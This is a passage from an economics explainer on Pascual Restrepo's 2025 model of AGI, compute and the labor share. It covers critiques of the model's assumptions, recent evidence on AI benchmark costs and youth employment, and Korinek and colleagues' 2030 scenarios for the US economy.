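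Restrepo also changed the comparison he uses. In 2018, he and Acemoglu answered Leontief's comparison of workers to horses by explaining why the two are different. In the slides for his talk on the AGI chapter, Restrepo uses the heading "A Country Of Geniuses," after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who described advanced AI as a country of geniuses in a data center. In this comparison, people are like a small country that trades with a huge, fast-growing one. Trade makes the small country richer, but its share of the two countries' combined income shrinks.

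Restrepo closes the chapter by discussing the loss of meaning. Work has given people an income and a sense that they improve life for others and "would be missed" if they stopped. He argues that work loses this meaning under AGI because living standards no longer depend appreciably on human skill.

The argument is convincing for workers as a group, measured against the size of the economy, but weaker in absolute terms. In the small economy, if half the workers leave, output falls by 25 units before AGI and by 50 units when Q is 39,600. Everyone else is so rich by then that the larger loss hardly matters to them. A single worker's contribution still equals that worker's wage, which has also doubled. Whether people would feel unneeded depends on which of these comparisons they care about, and that is outside the model.

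### From steering technology to sharing its income

In their earlier work, Acemoglu and Restrepo favor policies that reduce the incentives for excessive automation, encourage new tasks and improve education. These policies follow from the diagnosis in their brief for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, where they trace excessive automation to wages above workers' opportunity cost, the value of what workers would otherwise do with their time. They also warn that labor demand may not recover if schools and universities fail to teach the skills that new tasks require.

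In the 2025 chapter, Restrepo turns to how to share the income from compute and to the risks of a jagged transition. On the risks, he refers to *Optimal Gradualism*, his 2022 paper with Nils Lehr.

The small economy shows why his emphasis changed. At Q = 39,600, its 100 workers earn 100 in total and the owners of compute earn 9,900. If new tasks doubled each worker's CEU without changing the price of compute, total wages would rise by 100, or 1 per worker. Distributing a tenth of the income from compute equally among the workers would give each of them 9.9. Policies that raise wages can do a great deal for living standards when the labor share is 60%, but at this economy's 1%, living standards depend far more on who owns the compute.

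Other assumptions explain part of the change in advice. The 2025 model assumes perfectly competitive markets that always arrange production efficiently, so firms cannot automate too much. If wages exceeded workers' opportunity cost, as in the 2018 brief, firms could waste scarce compute on replacing people, and the older case for discouraging excessive automation would apply during the transition to AGI.

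Sharing the income from compute may also be harder than the 2025 model implies. In that model, compute grows at the same rate however much of the income its owners keep, so taxing them doesn't affect growth. In the 2018 model, the stock of capital depends on the return on saving, so a similar tax would discourage investment. If the same were true of data centers and chips, a government would have to weigh larger payments to workers now against slower growth in the compute that funds them.

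## Objections to the 2025 argument and the evidence so far

Most objections to Restrepo's chapter on AGI concern its assumptions, because his conclusions follow from them. The most detailed are in *Discussion*, a comment on the chapter written for the NBER volume by three economists at the research group MIT FutureTech (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025). They praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, but doubt that compute can replace all human work, that nothing else limits production, that workers will gain, and that compute will keep growing.

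### Work that people want people to do

Some work is valuable because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where fans care about human struggle and achievement. Restrepo's general answer is that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch.

Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organization, sees evidence in the history of older technologies that people value the human touch. In the group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* (2026), he points out that the player piano dates from 1895, yet hotels and bars still hire pianists. More than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, the most since at least 1850. Restaurants began to introduce tablets for ordering and paying in 2013, and the United States still has about 1.9 million waiters. Cardiff Garcia, host of the group's companion podcast, *AI and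 the Human Touch* (2026), adds that people still watch human chess champions even though computers beat them easily.

These numbers are less impressive relative to population. A reader of Ozimek's essay replied that the US population has grown more than 4.5-fold since 1900, while the number of musicians has grown only 2.5-fold. Player pianos and tablets are also much poorer substitutes for people than the AI therapist Restrepo imagines.

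Ozimek's example of a forged Picasso is harder for Restrepo to answer. The painting had sold for $2 million and was a perfect visual copy, but its owner was unhappy to learn that it was forged. More compute could not have helped, because the owner wanted a painting by Picasso. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's chapter, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin say that when customers want a human to do the work, AI could do it only by tricking them. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, argues that AI's training data contain no first-person experience. In his model, some work therefore stays human however cheap compute becomes.

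Keeping some work for people, such as sport, need not stop growth. Thompson and colleagues concede that growth requires only a weaker form of AGI, in which computers can do enough tasks for output to rise without limit.

However, the weaker definition does not guarantee that the labor share falls to zero. If people always spend 5% of their income on work that only humans can do, the workers who do it receive 5% of income, and their pay rises with output. Output can still grow without limit in this case, at 95% of the growth rate of compute.

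Ozimek conjectures that the human touch is a normal good, meaning people buy more of it as they get richer. This would preserve labor's share only if spending on human services grew at least as fast as income. If income rose tenfold and that spending only threefold, the share of income spent on human services would fall by 70%.

Benzell illustrates the difference with a Jewish ceremony for a firstborn son, in which the family pays five silver pieces to a kohen, a member of the priestly family. Religious law may always require a human recipient, though Fradkin can easily imagine a virtual one. But the payment is a fixed amount of silver, so it becomes a negligible part of a growing economy unless silver keeps gaining value.

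### Scarce materials and changing demand

Restrepo assumes that doubling labor and compute doubles output. Thompson and colleagues object that production may also need materials, such as rare earth minerals, that human work cannot readily supply. They write that Restrepo's results hold only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labor. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

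The objection weakens his account of growth more than his account of the labor share. If every unit of output requires a fixed amount of a mineral, growth stops once the economy uses the whole supply, and the mineral's owners receive almost all income. If firms can somewhat reduce the amount of the mineral they use per unit, growth continues more slowly. Compute can replace workers in either case, so the labor share still falls toward zero.

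Restrepo also assumes constant returns in what people want, because his formula turns work directly into economic value. If the economy produced twice as much of everything, people would value the total twice as much and divide their spending as before. But Thompson and colleagues note that people spend a larger share of their money on health care, entertainment and education as they become richer. They may also have enough of some goods, or want others mainly because few people can have them.

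Restrepo does not model such shifts. A move toward health care and education would help workers only if people still had to provide those services, but under AGI computers could provide them too. Workers have better prospects in producing goods that are valued for being exclusive. If rich audiences bid ever higher for seats at one singer's concerts, her income could keep pace with the economy, but few workers are in that position.

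Thompson and colleagues add that people whose basic needs are met may want to work to express themselves creatively or to keep learning. Supplementary work allows for some of this. But wanting to work does not create demand for what the work produces, and people who enjoy a job will often accept lower pay for it.

### What the wage guarantee covers

Restrepo's guarantee for total wages under AGI is relative to an economy with no automation. Thompson and colleagues start instead from today's economy, where some work is already automated.

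In the small economy with plentiful compute, the wage of workers who start when computers can already do one task falls from 3 to 1. The guarantee still holds, because the wage was only 0.5 before any automation. Thompson and colleagues cite research by Thompson and MIT economist David Autor, which found that wages have historically fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

Restrepo partly replies in the appendix to his chapter, where he proves that for any given set of algorithms, more compute never lowers total wages. Under his assumptions, total wages could therefore fall below today's level only because of new algorithms.

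In the podcast, Fradkin calls it "a ridiculous argument" that people could always break away and recreate the old economy. This objection misses the purpose of the no-AGI zone, which is only a way to work out what a competitive economy must pay and doesn't require anyone to move there.

Benzell's stronger criticism is that people in the zone would need wood, land and other resources that AI might use first. Building AI could also draw investment away from the equipment and training that make people productive. The model leaves this out because compute is its only form of capital.

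To the point about resources, Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise. To see what this rescues, suppose the small economy also has 50 units of land, and landowners always receive a tenth of income:

| | Total wages | Land rents | Income from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Q = 39,600 | 53 | 589 | 5,245 |
| Q = 399,600 | 42 | 4,676 | 42,044 |

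Wages rise at first, then fall below their starting point as more compute competes with workers for the same land. Wages and rents together rise from 50 to 4,718, as Restrepo predicts. Workers who own land end up far better off, but those who own none end up worse off.

Restrepo argues that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." That is true of people as a whole, but many workers own no land. He also replies that AGI would expand the supply of land and energy, but in this example that would protect wages only if the supply kept growing as fast as compute.

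The guarantee also assumes that workers receive their marginal product, the amount they add to output. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power and change how the economy distributes income. Restrepo's chapter doesn't answer this objection, and his proposals for sharing the income from compute would face opposition from the same owners.

Fradkin doubts that workers would have any marginal product in an automated chip factory, but Restrepo's model adds a worker's output to the computers', so people never hinder production. Fradkin also considers ownership an important omission, since people who own the machines could live well without wages.

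### Whether compute can keep growing

Thompson and colleagues argue that growth in compute, which Restrepo takes as given, could slow, and that some work may need more compute than anyone can afford. Their example is ARC-AGI-2, a test of whether AI can understand and apply unfamiliar rules. In August 2025, the best AI score was 16%, compared with an average of 62% for people, even though the cost per task had risen more than a thousandfold.

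Progress in AI has since made this example out of date. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% by November 2026 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also been falling, by about 13-fold a year, Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). The rate varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual declines of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 25-fold on another.

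Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that human labor would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch AI's estimate implies a much faster decline, but it is based on benchmark prices, which leave out the cost of fitting AI into a workplace.

AI can still cost more than people. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, an earlier OpenAI model scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar games, for about $26,000. Human testers cost roughly $12.78 per game attempted, so the same money would have paid for about 2,000 attempts. High test scores also do not ensure good work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 trial in which six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from the organization's own work, and none met its standard for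 an employee.

Doubts about long-run growth remain. Thompson and colleagues report that annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Graphics chips, which most AI systems use, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can compensate for slower hardware progress for a time. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

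In Restrepo's model, halving the compute needed for every task has the same effect on output and the labor share as doubling the total supply of compute. But once compute requirements reach their final level, only a larger supply can bring the labor share closer to zero.

For now, compute is growing fast. Epoch AI finds that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Benzell points out that in an economy where machines can do everything, growth depends on how much income people save and reinvest. Thompson and colleagues warn that the amount of compute could level off if automation stops being profitable. The labor share would then level off above zero.

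Even if Restrepo is right about the limit, the economy could take a very long time to approach it. Benzell sees a more than 90% chance that the labor share falls dramatically within 100 years of AGI, to perhaps 5–20%, but a less than 10% chance that it falls below 1%. People in a few essential jobs might still earn a large part of all income. Before reading the chapter, he saw a 70% chance that average real wages would be higher than today, and Fradkin saw an 80% chance. Reading it barely changed their views.

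### What the labor market shows

Restrepo's limit describes an economy where computers can do all bottleneck work, so today's data cannot test it, though they can show whether AI has begun to displace workers.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, study payroll records from ADP for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They find no economy-wide displacement through June 2026. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

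Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers. The gap among young workers comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does tasks in place of people.

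Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the occupations were diverging before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern.

Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, sees no significant effect of AI on the US labor market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and it had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Anthropic's Claude than among other workers. This is compatible with the payroll data, because an occupation's unemployment figures leave out graduates who never got a first job in it.

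In the payroll data, employment has adjusted but base pay has not. Restrepo's AGI model cannot produce this pattern, because everyone in it works and only wages adjust. If AI is responsible, the pattern is better described as displacement in the 2018 sense, in an economy that still depends on people for other tasks.

### Scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate how different rates of AI progress would affect the US economy by 2030. They published it through the Anthropic Institute, and Restrepo and Lashkari commented on a draft. In their model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work. They assume how many new tasks appear for each automated one.

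| Scenario | New tasks per automated task | GDP, compared with no AI | Average wage, compared with no AI | Labor share | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.5 | +1.6% | +0.7% | 59.4% | 3.9% |
| Substantial | 0.25 | +8.3% | +2.1% | 56.1% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 0 | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% | 11.9% |

Labor's share starts at 60%. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is almost the same as it would be without AI, so nearly all the additional output goes to the owners of capital. Wages end up 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than they would be without AI, and 34% higher in other occupations.

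Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The large fall in the labor share partly reflects their assumption that no new tasks appear. Wages depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9% lower than without AI if capital responds weakly to higher returns, and 30% higher if investors supply as much as firms want at the usual return. In the 2018 model, wages recover through the same mechanism.

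According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Current figures cannot show which scenario is more accurate, because the scenarios diverge mostly after 2027. Korinek and colleagues write that the small effects so far could mean either that AI's impact will stay modest or that a much larger change has just begun.

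Even the extreme scenario is far from Restrepo's limit, because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Electricians and construction workers earn more in that scenario because AI makes the rest of the economy more productive but cannot do their work. They resemble the workers in the small economy whose high wage lasted only until computers could do the second task.
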